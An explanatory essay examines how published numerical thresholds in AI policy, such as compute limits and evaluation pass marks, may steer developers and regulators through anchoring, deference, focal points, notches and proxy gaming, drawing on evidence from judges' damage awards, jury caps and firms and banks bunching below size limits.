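# Published numerical thresholds in AI policy and how they shape what counts as enough

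## The kinds of numbers in AI policy and the ways a number can change behaviour

The European Union attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a published amount of computation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have each adopted a safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability. Evaluators who test for that ability may compare a model's results with a numerical cut-off. Formally, such a number only separates models that need a further step from models that do not, but people may also take it as a statement of how much caution is enough. A developer whose model is just below a threshold may then do less than it would have done without one, and a regulator may choose a figure because it already exists.

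Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that happens, because different causes can produce the same conduct. A company that stops just short of a legal limit may be saving money, or it may be deferring to the experts it assumes set the limit. The difference matters because a legislature that phases in duties gradually removes the financial reason to stop short but not the deference.

### Three kinds of number

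Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can include fractions. Because the counts are so large, people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A developer would therefore need around 1,000 of these chips running for a year to reach 10^25, and around 10,000 to reach 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that the smaller run would cost about $7 million and the larger about $70 million, counting only the computation for the main training run.

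A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model or its developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. These thresholds stay fixed, but training compute for the largest systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, it grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months.

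A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, the threshold might be that a model could give a person with little training serious help in making a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as policies of this type. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early attempts and observes that a capability threshold does not replace an estimate of risk. Whoever sets the threshold has already decided how much risk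 to accept, often without writing the amount down. A policy could instead state a likelihood and size of harm, but estimates for rare and novel catastrophes vary so widely that they may not yield a clear threshold.

A pass mark is the score or ratio on a particular test that people take to show whether a model is below or above a capability threshold. Suppose an evaluator measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. The evaluator treats the model as below the threshold for biological weapons as long as participants with the model's help score less than twice as high as those without it. The pass mark is then a ratio of two. It applies to one test, with one group of participants and one way of scoring, but a reader of the summary could easily mistake it for a measurement of the dangerous ability itself.

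### Filters and verdicts

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. A regulator needs a simple way to find the few models worth examining, and a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test. They argue that exceeding a threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment. Comparing the results with capability thresholds should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

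They stop there because the link from compute to danger is a chain of three loose correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. But larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and the risk from a given ability depends heavily on who wants to misuse it and how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler infer that cruder measures should carry lighter and more provisional duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise advises against relying on training compute alone, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers still disagree about whether it is a good enough proxy.

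Older regulation uses the same kind of filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and looks more closely only if it does. This doesn't mean that everything below that concentration is safe, but a person who reads the number as a verdict will infer that it is. The American executive order set its general threshold high enough to catch future models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. As a filter, the threshold meant that the government wanted to hear about the next generation of models, but anyone who read it as a verdict would have concluded that every model then known was safe.

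The EU's legislators built in some protection against reading the threshold as a verdict. A provider above 10^25 FLOP may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may classify a model below the line as posing such risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. People repeat the number more readily than these provisos. If they have come to treat a filter as a verdict, developers below the line should be testing less than they did before the threshold was published, or citing their position below it as the reason for skipping a test. A pass mark is meant to be a verdict, since a score under it permits a developer to go on without stronger safeguards. The risk is that people treat a verdict about one test as a verdict about the ability it was designed to measure.

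### Anchoring and information

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to shift toward a number they have just considered, even when that number is uninformative. Experimenters usually ask participants whether some quantity is higher or lower than a given figure and then ask for an estimate, which tends to be closer to the figure than it otherwise would be. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, reports a large average effect of about 0.83 standard deviations, which remains large after correction for journals' preference for positive results. If anchoring affected AI policy, officials who had just heard "10^25" would propose lower limits than officials who had just heard "10^27", even if both groups knew that the figure was arbitrary and had no legal force.

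That test is demanding, perhaps too much so, because the same meta-analysis found reduced or even null effects when the number was random. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, varied the conditions directly and found that numbers with less bearing on the answer had weaker effects, while more extreme numbers had stronger ones. So an effect from an admittedly arbitrary figure would be good evidence of anchoring, but the lack of one would not show that a real threshold has no anchoring effect, since a real threshold always has some apparent bearing on the question. It is also uncertain whether high stakes protect people. The meta-analysis associates incentives with weaker anchoring, whereas the experiment found that they made little or no difference.

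People can also move toward a number because they assume, reasonably, that whoever chose it knew something. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, law professor Richard McAdams counts this as one of two ways that law changes conduct without punishment, along with coordination. Defaults on forms work partly this way. McKenzie and colleagues showed in 2006 that people see a default as an implicit recommendation from the policy makers who set it, a result that *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* revisits with 602 participants. A small developer might similarly reason that if experts put the line at 10^25, they must have found little to worry about below it.

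An effect of this kind should fade, though probably not completely, once people learn that the number had a weak basis, for example that its drafters picked a convenient round figure. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions*, had participants guess whether a hidden "truth ball" was blue or yellow from a series of draws. Some draws showed the truth ball and others showed "noise balls", which were half blue and half yellow and therefore uninformative. Sometimes the experimenters then disclosed that an earlier draw had been noise. Beliefs moved about 50 per cent less after such a retraction than after a new draw that should have shifted them by the same amount, and the shortfall persisted among participants who understood the task well. A published threshold could therefore keep some influence after its drafters disowned the reasoning, even without anchoring. Separating this effect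 from anchoring would require a comparison group that had never seen the number.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked residents of New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place or time. Over half named Grand Central Station, and almost everyone named noon. Each person chose what they expected the other person to choose. An option that parties settle on for this reason is called a focal point, and it only needs to stand out.

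McAdams (2000), in *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argued that a legal rule can serve as a focal point even apart from its sanctions. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested part of this idea with a laboratory game in which two players each decide whether to insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the first does best and the second gets nothing; if both insist, both lose. The players therefore want different outcomes, but both want to avoid the clash. When a message highlighted one outcome, the players tended to reach it, even when they could see that a random mechanical process had selected the message. A message from another participant worked significantly better than the random one only when that participant had earned the role on merit.

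Evidence from a real market bears more closely on the worry about thresholds. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) examines a sample of American credit card issuers in the 1980s, most of which faced a state limit on the interest they could charge. Knittel and Stango reported in the working-paper version that well over half of the issuers charged exactly their state's maximum, and that a statistically significant share did so even where competition would have produced a lower rate and the limit should have had no effect. The issuers had converged on a price without having to discuss it, and the maximum had become the norm. The pattern weakened by the end of the decade as the market became national.

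*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that conspicuous labels helped players coordinate when payoffs were equal but lost much of their effect when payoffs differed even very slightly. McAdams and Nadler's players followed the message even though their interests conflicted, perhaps because a message addressed to both players is a stronger signal than a label on one of the choices. If so, a number that a government announces should coordinate companies of unequal size better than one that merely circulates among them.

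A focal point would lead later drafters to copy 10^26 FLOP exactly, whereas anchoring would only draw their choices toward it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny", as one would expect of a focal point. This is weak evidence on its own, because people who think in powers of ten have few round numbers to choose from, and two legislatures could arrive at the same one independently. Copying is more convincing evidence when it extends to arbitrary details of wording, or when the later drafters had a good reason to choose something else.

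### Notches and gamed proxies

A notch is a line at which obligations or costs jump, which gives those near it a reason to stay on the side with fewer obligations or lower costs. The wish to avoid expense is enough to explain this response. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can get under the European line by cutting a tenth of the computation, whereas one planning 3 × 10^25 would have to cut two thirds. The sign of a notch is therefore bunching, meaning more models just on the favourable side of the line, and fewer just beyond it, than a smooth distribution would show. If legislators move the line, the bunching should move too.

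Heim and Koessler regard compute as hard to circumvent because a developer who trains with less of it, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. That argument is convincing for large cuts in compute but weak for a cut of a tenth. Bunching of AI models just below a threshold would also be hard to detect, because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that none of the regimes it examined has an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute, so a cluster of reports just under a threshold might reflect either smaller training runs or selective counting of compute.

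Creative accounting is part of a wider problem with proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing a rule is about, as training compute is used in place of danger. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a steady statistical pattern usually breaks down when the authorities start using it as a means of control. He recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that he meant this as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's restatement in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper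 on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Tests of AI models can be gamed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) mentions training on data that include the test items, selective reporting of results and tuning a model to please the people who rate it. Compute thresholds can be gamed too, despite Heim and Koessler's argument. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, to obtain frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model already trained, or use more computation when the model answers questions. All four change the methods, so they are consistent with the claim that less compute with the same methods gives a weaker model.

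Gaming should open a gap between a score and the quantity it is meant to measure, but some gap appears even when everyone is honest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a regulator who cannot observe the true goal, G, and so admits only cases whose measured score, M, reaches a cut-off. If M equals G plus random error, high scores are partly due to luck. When true differences and errors follow bell curves of equal width, a case that scores two units above the average is, on average, truly only one unit above it. The same applies when low scores pass. A developer who tests several versions of a model and releases the first to fall under a pass mark has selected partly for a lucky test. Gaming is the better explanation when the gap widens after the score starts to have consequences, and when it is widest among those with most to gain. Regulators also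 have a stake in this judgement. Goodhart notes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate.

### Telling the routes apart

One number can work through several of these routes at once. A legislature might copy 10^26 as a focal point, and a developer might then shrink a training run to avoid the duties the law attaches to that threshold. The signs are therefore best read separately for each group that responds to the number.

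| Route | Why people respond | What one would observe | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | They have just considered the number | Judgments shift toward it even when it is arbitrary and has no legal force | Trust in the experts behind the number |
| Information | They assume that experts chose it for a reason | The effect shrinks, perhaps not to zero, when its origin is discredited | Anchoring, in whatever effect remains |
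| Focal point | Each expects the others to settle on it | Exact copying, even where the number binds nobody | Independent choice of the same round number |
| Notch | Costs or duties jump at the line | Bunching on the cheaper side, which moves when the line moves | Misreported figures |
| Gaming of a proxy | Passing pays, and the score is easier to change than the real quantity | A gap between score and reality that widens once the score has consequences | Luck among cases selected for their scores |

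## How legal numbers pull judges and juries

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. After each spin, they asked the participant whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of the United Nations than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65.

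*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) attributes the anchoring effect to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number in front of them, move toward an answer that seems right, and stop too soon. Starting from a given number is often reasonable. A car's sticker price, for instance, is a good first guess at what a buyer will pay. But insufficient adjustment explains the effect of absurd anchors less convincingly. Students who first considered whether the average textbook in their campus bookstore cost more or less than $7,163.52 gave higher estimates than students who had not, though few of them can have used that figure as a first guess. Selective recall explains this case better. To reject the figure, the students thought of the most expensive textbooks they knew, and they still had those books in mind when they estimated the average. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of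 Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) proposes that an anchor makes people think more about the features it shares with whatever they are judging and less about the features that differ.

A newer explanation of anchoring suggests that a threshold may change the figures people write down without changing how careful they are. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes experiments in which Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon asked people to estimate the weights of a raccoon and a giraffe. People who estimated the raccoon's weight first gave lower weights for the giraffe. But estimating the raccoon's weight first made no difference when the question was how many grand pianos would balance a giraffe. Frederick and Mochon concluded that an anchor distorts how people convert an impression into units, but doesn't change the impression itself. If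 they are right, a judge who has just seen a small sum will award less for an injury without thinking it any less serious. Likewise, an official who has just seen a low compute threshold would propose a lower number without being any more worried about AI.

### A filter that lowered awards

Federal courts in the United States generally hear a lawsuit under state law only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Gensler and Michalski (2024), in *Altered Stakes*, sum up Congress's policy as admitting "only the big ones". Like a compute threshold, the figure is a filter. It determines which cases a federal judge will consider and has no bearing on how much an injured person should receive.

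In 2001 Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich published an experiment in which federal magistrate judges read about a hypothetical lawsuit. A delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff, the company had admitted liability, and the judge only had to set the damages. Some of the judges named an award without ruling on anything else. The others first ruled on a motion by the company to dismiss the case for falling short of the $75,000 minimum. The injuries were clearly worth more than that, so virtually all of these judges denied the motion. They then awarded $882,000 on average, about 29 per cent less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who had seen no motion.

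Federal judges almost certainly knew the $75,000 figure already, and these judges had just decided that it was no obstacle to the case. The sample was small, however, with 66 judges in the group without the motion and 50 in the group with it, according to the legal news site Above the Law. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of experiments, puts the effect at 0.42 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from almost zero to nearly twice that. Some of the motion's effect could also have come from what it seemed to tell the judges about the case. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that the judges might have taken it as a sign that the company thought the case was worth very little. That would be an odd inference from a frivolous motion, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

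The same researchers found similar effects from numbers that judges are supposed to disregard. Judges who learned that the plaintiff had been willing to settle for $175,000 awarded less than judges who learned of no offer, and judges who learned that the plaintiff would take no less than $10 million awarded more. All of them were reminded that the rules of evidence forbid using such offers. In another experiment, administrative law judges set compensation for a worker whose supervisor had called her racial epithets and then fired her. The worker mentioned seeing a similar case on a television court show. The median award was $6,250 if she gave no figure, and $50,000 if she added that the plaintiff on television had won $415,300.

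A number pulls people's answers toward it, so it raises answers that would have been lower and lowers those that would have been higher. A legal minimum should therefore pull down any answer that would have exceeded it. For example, if a rule required at least 20 hours of expert testing for each new AI model, a developer that would have spent 200 hours on an unusually capable model might spend 150 and consider that generous.

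### Caps that raised awards

Many American states cap the damages that a jury may award, usually because legislators fear excessive awards. A cap prevents awards above it, but *Determining Punitive Damages* (2002), a review of research on juries, notes that the great majority of cases end in low or moderate awards. Even a moderate cap is therefore large compared with the award in most cases, and might pull awards up.

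Michael Saks and colleagues found both effects in 1997, according to the same review. They asked students to set an award for pain and suffering, and told some of them that a cap applied. The cap lowered awards and narrowed their spread when the injury was severe, but raised awards and widened their spread when it was less severe. Hinsz and Indahl (1995), in *Assimilation to Anchors for Damage Awards in a Mock Civil Trial*, also found that awards moved toward a given number, whether they presented it as a limit or as a recommendation. They add that a limit may make the award seem less fair to jurors.

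Punitive damages punish the defendant and are awarded on top of compensation. In Robbennolt and Studebaker's two experiments in *Anchoring in the Courtroom* (1999), higher caps on punitive damages led to larger and more varied punitive awards. A cap well above what people would otherwise have awarded led to larger and more varied awards than no cap. The caps also affected compensatory awards, to which they did not apply. *The Effects Of Punitive Damage Limitations And Split-Recovery Statutes* reports the same pattern among college students who read about a patient infected with HIV by a company's blood products. Punitive awards rose as the cap went from $50,000 to $300,000 to $5 million, and students with the $5 million cap awarded more than students with no cap.

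A ceiling can widen the spread of awards, and part of the reason may be that larger awards vary more in dollar terms. Rachlinski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked judges to sentence a man for the same killing in either years or months. The group with the longer average sentence also had the wider spread, roughly in proportion. A cap might also pull some jurors more than others. Whatever the reason, a regulator who published a limit far above normal practice to make decisions more uniform could make them less so.

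By 2002 at least nine states had forbidden courts to tell jurors about a cap on punitive damages. The rule doesn't work if a juror has already heard of the cap, and it can't keep the cap from judges, who have to know the law. Rachlinski and colleagues therefore tested judges too. Canada's Supreme Court capped awards for pain and suffering in 1978, and Canadian judges know this well, so the researchers varied only whether the case materials mentioned the current amount. The plaintiff had lasting neck stiffness and headaches after a road accident, and the researchers expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000. The cap was between $332,236 and $367,160, depending on the year of the test. Newly elected judges in New York read a similar case, which for some of them included an invented cap of $750,000.

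| Judges | Who mentioned the cap | Median award, cap not mentioned | Median award, cap mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | The defendant | $45,000 (19 judges) | $100,000 (26 judges) |
| Canadian | Nobody in particular | $55,000 (15 judges) | $60,000 (16 judges) |
| Canadian | The plaintiff | $87,500 (14 judges) | $97,500 (22 judges) |
| New York | Nobody in particular | $100,000 (28 judges) | $250,000 (30 judges) |

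Almost all of the Canadian effect came from the version in which the defendant raised the cap. A defendant who reminds the court that it cannot award more than $332,236 seems to expect a large award, so the judges may have concluded that the injuries were worse than they looked. When the reminder was not attributed to anyone, the median rose by only $5,000. That explanation does not work for New York, where the cap did not come from either party. But those judges were new to the bench, and they may have learned from the cap how much such cases can be worth. So there is good evidence that caps pull awards, but it is uncertain how much of the effect is due to anchoring in the strict sense.

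A pass mark in AI evaluation can work like a high cap. If the pass mark for uplift is a ratio of two, a developer that would otherwise have worried about a ratio of 1.5 may see that as comfortably low.

### Random numbers and vague standards

A German experiment best rules out the possibility that a number affects sentences because of the information it carries. In a 2006 paper, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a hypothetical defendant. The participants said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than the total on the dice, and then set it. Higher totals led to longer sentences. The paper's three experiments had between 39 and 52 participants each, and Bystranowski and colleagues calculate that the sentences given after high and low numbers differed by 0.71 to 0.83 standard deviations. Rachlinski and colleagues regard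 the dice as the only transparently irrelevant anchor in the earlier research on judges, but suspect that such a strange procedure kept the participants from taking the task seriously. Random numbers tend to be weak anchors, so the dice result is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary cases.

*Anchoring effect* reports that trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience still moved their sentences toward prosecutors' demands, a more ordinary source of numbers. Englich reports in *Blind or Biased?* that the demand also influences defence lawyers, who recommend sentences closer to it although they have good reason to resist it. Opponents of a proposed AI threshold might likewise respond with a figure closer to the proposal than the one they would have named if they had spoken first.

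Much of AI policy depends on judging whether a precaution is adequate, and that judgment need not be a number. Feldman, Schurr and Teichman (2016), in *Anchoring Legal Standards*, tested such judgments by showing people an anchor and then asking them to interpret a vague legal norm. The anchors shifted the interpretations of both students and experienced lawyers, in settings that included accident law, corporate law and copyright. The effect held even when participants gave a yes-or-no judgment that did not use the numerical scale. This suggests that anchors do more than distort how people convert impressions into numbers, since a yes-or-no judgment requires no such conversion.

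In 1996, by contrast, Chapman and Bornstein found that mock jurors awarded more money to a plaintiff who demanded more, although they did not think the harm was more severe. The two results are compatible if anchors change people's standards but not their view of the facts. A published threshold could then change how much precaution an official thinks a model requires without changing how dangerous they think it is. Neither experiment tested this directly, but this version of the effect would matter most for AI policy.

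### How well the findings hold up

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. Compared with no anchor, an anchor moved judgments by 0.58 standard deviations on average. The average difference between high and low anchors was 0.91, larger as expected if they move judgments in opposite directions. After the researchers corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the two figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62. For damages caps alone the estimate was 0.99, but it rests on five comparisons and has a margin of error from 0.11 to 1.87, so the true effect of caps could be very small or very large.

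*Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, also found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. The evidence is weaker for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see but are not asked to compare with anything. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that the number on an American football player's jersey altered predictions of how he would play. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that such effects do not hold up, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* likewise finds reduced or null effects for incidental numbers. Merely seeing "10^25" in a headline should therefore not anchor a person's judgment, but a drafter who has to say whether 10^25 is too high is still at risk, because that question calls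 for exactly the comparison that produces anchoring.

The same meta-analysis finds reduced or null effects when the anchor and the judgment concern different dimensions. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, did produce anchoring across units, so such a mismatch does not always prevent it. Still, a compute threshold should pull other compute thresholds more strongly than it pulls a testing budget or the length of a safety review. If publishing the 10^25 threshold led developers to test less, anchoring would be a doubtful explanation, and a better one would be that they mistakenly believed the threshold certified safety.

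Expertise offers limited protection against anchoring. In experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, Bystranowski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. Professionals also showed a smaller effect when high anchors were compared with low ones, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Guthrie and Rachlinski (2006), in *Insurers, Illusions of Judgment & Litigation*, found that insurers resisted several cognitive illusions better than other people involved in lawsuits, though not completely. This may be because insurers routinely value claims and find out what they eventually cost. Officials who set AI thresholds have had few such chances to learn from outcomes. A government would also find it hard to staff a committee with people who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring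 are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 estimates and found no dependable way to measure how susceptible a given person is.

Hypothetical cases may also exaggerate the effect. Seidman Diamond, Murphy and colleagues examined real jury deliberations in 31 cases in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (2011) and found that jurors treated lawyers' figures critically. Jurors often thought the sums requested for pain and suffering were outrageous, and their verdicts reflected this. In Maryland, by contrast, Shawn Bushway and colleagues studied cases in which someone had made a mistake on the worksheet for the recommended sentence, and Rachlinski and colleagues report that the mistaken recommendations influenced judges' sentences. The judges had good reason to trust an official worksheet, so they may have been deferring to a source more than anchoring on a number. Jurors know that a plaintiff's lawyer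 wants a large number. A threshold in a statute is more like the Maryland worksheet than a lawyer's request, and people may be slower to question it.

### From the courtroom to the drafting committee

The judges in these experiments read a short case at a conference and answered within the session. A committee that drafts a rule has months, a staff, rival proposals and a duty to give reasons. Each of these might weaken anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. Some studies find that people who must explain their decisions anchor less, yet when Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked administrative law judges for explanations, anchoring did not decrease. In the meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, effects were somewhat smaller with longer case materials (0.43, against 0.55 for short ones), but the difference could be chance. Where a competing number was present, the effect was smaller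 in studies that had a group with no anchor (0.40, against 0.63 without a competing number), but larger in studies that compared high and low anchors. Deliberation probably reduces anchoring without eliminating it, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

The first figure can also become harder to change over time, an effect that an experiment lasting minutes cannot detect. Over several months, staff may use the figure to estimate costs, and companies may draft amendments around it. The committee then has practical reasons to keep it, so it could remain even if the original anchor no longer influenced any member.

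Drafting AI policy resembles awarding damages more in the kind of judgment required than in the setting. Pain and suffering has no market price, so judges have little to guide them when they turn a sense of severity into dollars. Drafters face the same difficulty when they turn a concern about future models into a number of operations, and the figures already published look relevant to the task.

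The units of a threshold could also matter. When Rachlinski and colleagues asked judges to set a sentence for the same killing, those who answered in years gave 9.7 years on average, while those who answered in months gave the equivalent of 5.5 years. In a compute threshold, the tenfold step from 10^25 to 10^26 looks small because the exponent rises by only one. A drafter might accept it more readily than raising a limit from $10 million to $100 million.

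Agreement among drafters on a threshold would be weak evidence that they had chosen well. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Awards* warns that even a non-binding schedule of awards may push juries toward similar sums in cases that differ in important ways, making awards less variable but also less valid. A compute threshold shared by several governments could similarly lead them to treat models alike when their dangers differ.

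The $75,000 experiment would be easy to adapt to AI. Officials and developers' safety staff would all read the same description of a model, and some would first rule on whether it exceeded a compute threshold that it plainly did exceed. All would then say how many weeks of testing the model needed. The Canadian results suggest that the threshold should not come from anyone with a stake in the answer. The experimenters should tell another group that they drew the number at random, to rule out trust in whoever set it as the explanation. Because compute is measured in operations and testing in weeks, a clear effect would be stronger evidence than the same effect on the choice of a second compute threshold.

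## Banks and firms that stay below a size limit

A business near a size limit can often save money by staying below it, whereas the judges who awarded less after ruling on the $75,000 minimum had nothing to gain from a lower figure. Economists have detailed records of how many businesses fall on each side of such limits, so they can measure how businesses respond more precisely than psychologists can measure how a number influences a judge.

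### Measuring the response to a notch

In *Bunching*, a review of the method, Kleven (2016) distinguishes notches, where costs jump, from kinks, where they start to rise faster. For example, a tax creates a kink when a higher rate applies only to income above some amount.

Suppose a rule costs each firm with 50 or more employees €12,000 a year. Each extra employee adds €5,000 a year to a firm's profit until the firm reaches its best size, the one it would choose without the rule. A firm whose best size is 51 would gain €10,000 by growing from 49 to 51 but would pay €12,000 for the rule, so it stays at 49. A firm whose best size is 52 would gain €15,000 by growing from 49, which is more than the rule costs, so it grows to 52.

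To measure the response, an economist counts the firms of each size, sets aside the sizes near the line, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve gives the number of firms to expect near the line if there were no rule. These counts are also invented:

| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms counted |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 110 | 113 |
| 48 | 105 | 115 |
| 49 | 100 | 150 |
| 50 | 95 | 50 |
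| 51 | 90 | 72 |
| 52 | 85 | 85 |

The curve predicts 315 firms with 47 to 49 employees, but there are 378, an excess of 63 firms, or 20 per cent. The same number are missing at 50 and 51 employees, which suggests that the extra firms stayed below the limit. The economist can also use the gap to estimate the cost of the rule. Firms are missing at 51 employees but not at 52, which implies that a firm will give up two employees to stay at 49, but not three. If each employee is worth €5,000 a year in profit, the rule must cost between €10,000 and €15,000 a year.

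People favour round numbers, so an economist has to check whether firms also cluster at round-number sizes where no rule begins. The method also assumes that the threshold has no effect on firms far from it. If firms start limiting their growth years before they reach it, this distorts both the curve and the estimate of the excess.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. A firm of that size has had to set up a works council, for example, and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these laws from the bunching of firms just below 50 employees, using data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007. They added the laws to a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms, then looked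 for the cost that best reproduced the sizes of real firms. That cost was equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, or €46,000 a year for a firm paying 50 people €40,000 each.

The harm to the economy is harder to estimate, because the same amount of bunching can go with very different losses. An earlier version of the paper by Garicano and colleagues, with data from 2002 to 2007, put the loss below 1 per cent of GDP if wages can fall to absorb the cost of the laws, but above 5 per cent if they cannot. Workers lost most in both cases and small firms gained, presumably because they could hire from the same pool of workers without bearing that cost.

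A firm that reports 49 employees may have turned down work to avoid hiring, or it may employ 52 and underreport, perhaps by leaving out some part-time staff. The bunching looks the same either way, but a firm that only misreports its size has not given up any output, so an estimate that treated every report as accurate would exaggerate the economic loss. To tell the two apart, an economist would need a second record that firms have less reason to falsify, such as the social security contributions paid for each worker.

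### American banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

American banking law contains many size limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*, policymakers have set them one law and one regulation at a time, mostly by total assets. For instance, governance and auditing requirements tighten at $500 million and again at $1 billion, and banks below $5 billion file simpler quarterly reports.

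The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, imposed heavier requirements on banks at two higher asset thresholds. Above $10 billion, a bank faced a cap on the fees it could collect from debit-card payments and supervision by a new consumer protection agency. If it stayed above $10 billion for four consecutive quarters, it also had to run annual stress tests, which forecast its losses in a severe downturn, and publish the results. At $50 billion, a bank became subject to stricter standards, including for capital and liquidity (its ability to pay out cash at short notice).

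Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that banks clustered just below $10 billion in assets. Its researchers examined quarterly records of banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion. The share of these records below $10 billion rose from 48 per cent in the five years before Dodd-Frank to 77 per cent in the five years after it, according to figures in The MReport, a mortgage trade magazine. The researchers found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion. Because one bank can supply many quarterly records, the shift reflects fewer separate decisions than the number of records suggests.

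Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and total loans more slowly. This suggests that they were doing less business, not only trimming their assets just before each report. Vincent Hui, a director at the consulting firm Cornerstone Advisors, told The MReport that he thought banks were putting off crossing the thresholds while they prepared for the expense. A bank that is ready to cross has a reason to go well past the line, for example by merging with another bank, because it can then spread the new costs over much more business.

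Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated the cost of regulation from the bunching of banks just below the size thresholds. They put it at 0.41 per cent of annual profit for a bank at the $10 billion threshold. At $50 billion it was 0.52 per cent, according to a summary from Columbia Business School. According to the same summary, the bunching did not exist before Dodd-Frank and did not appear at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain it. In a later version, Alvero and colleagues reported that these costs are substantial in dollars but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

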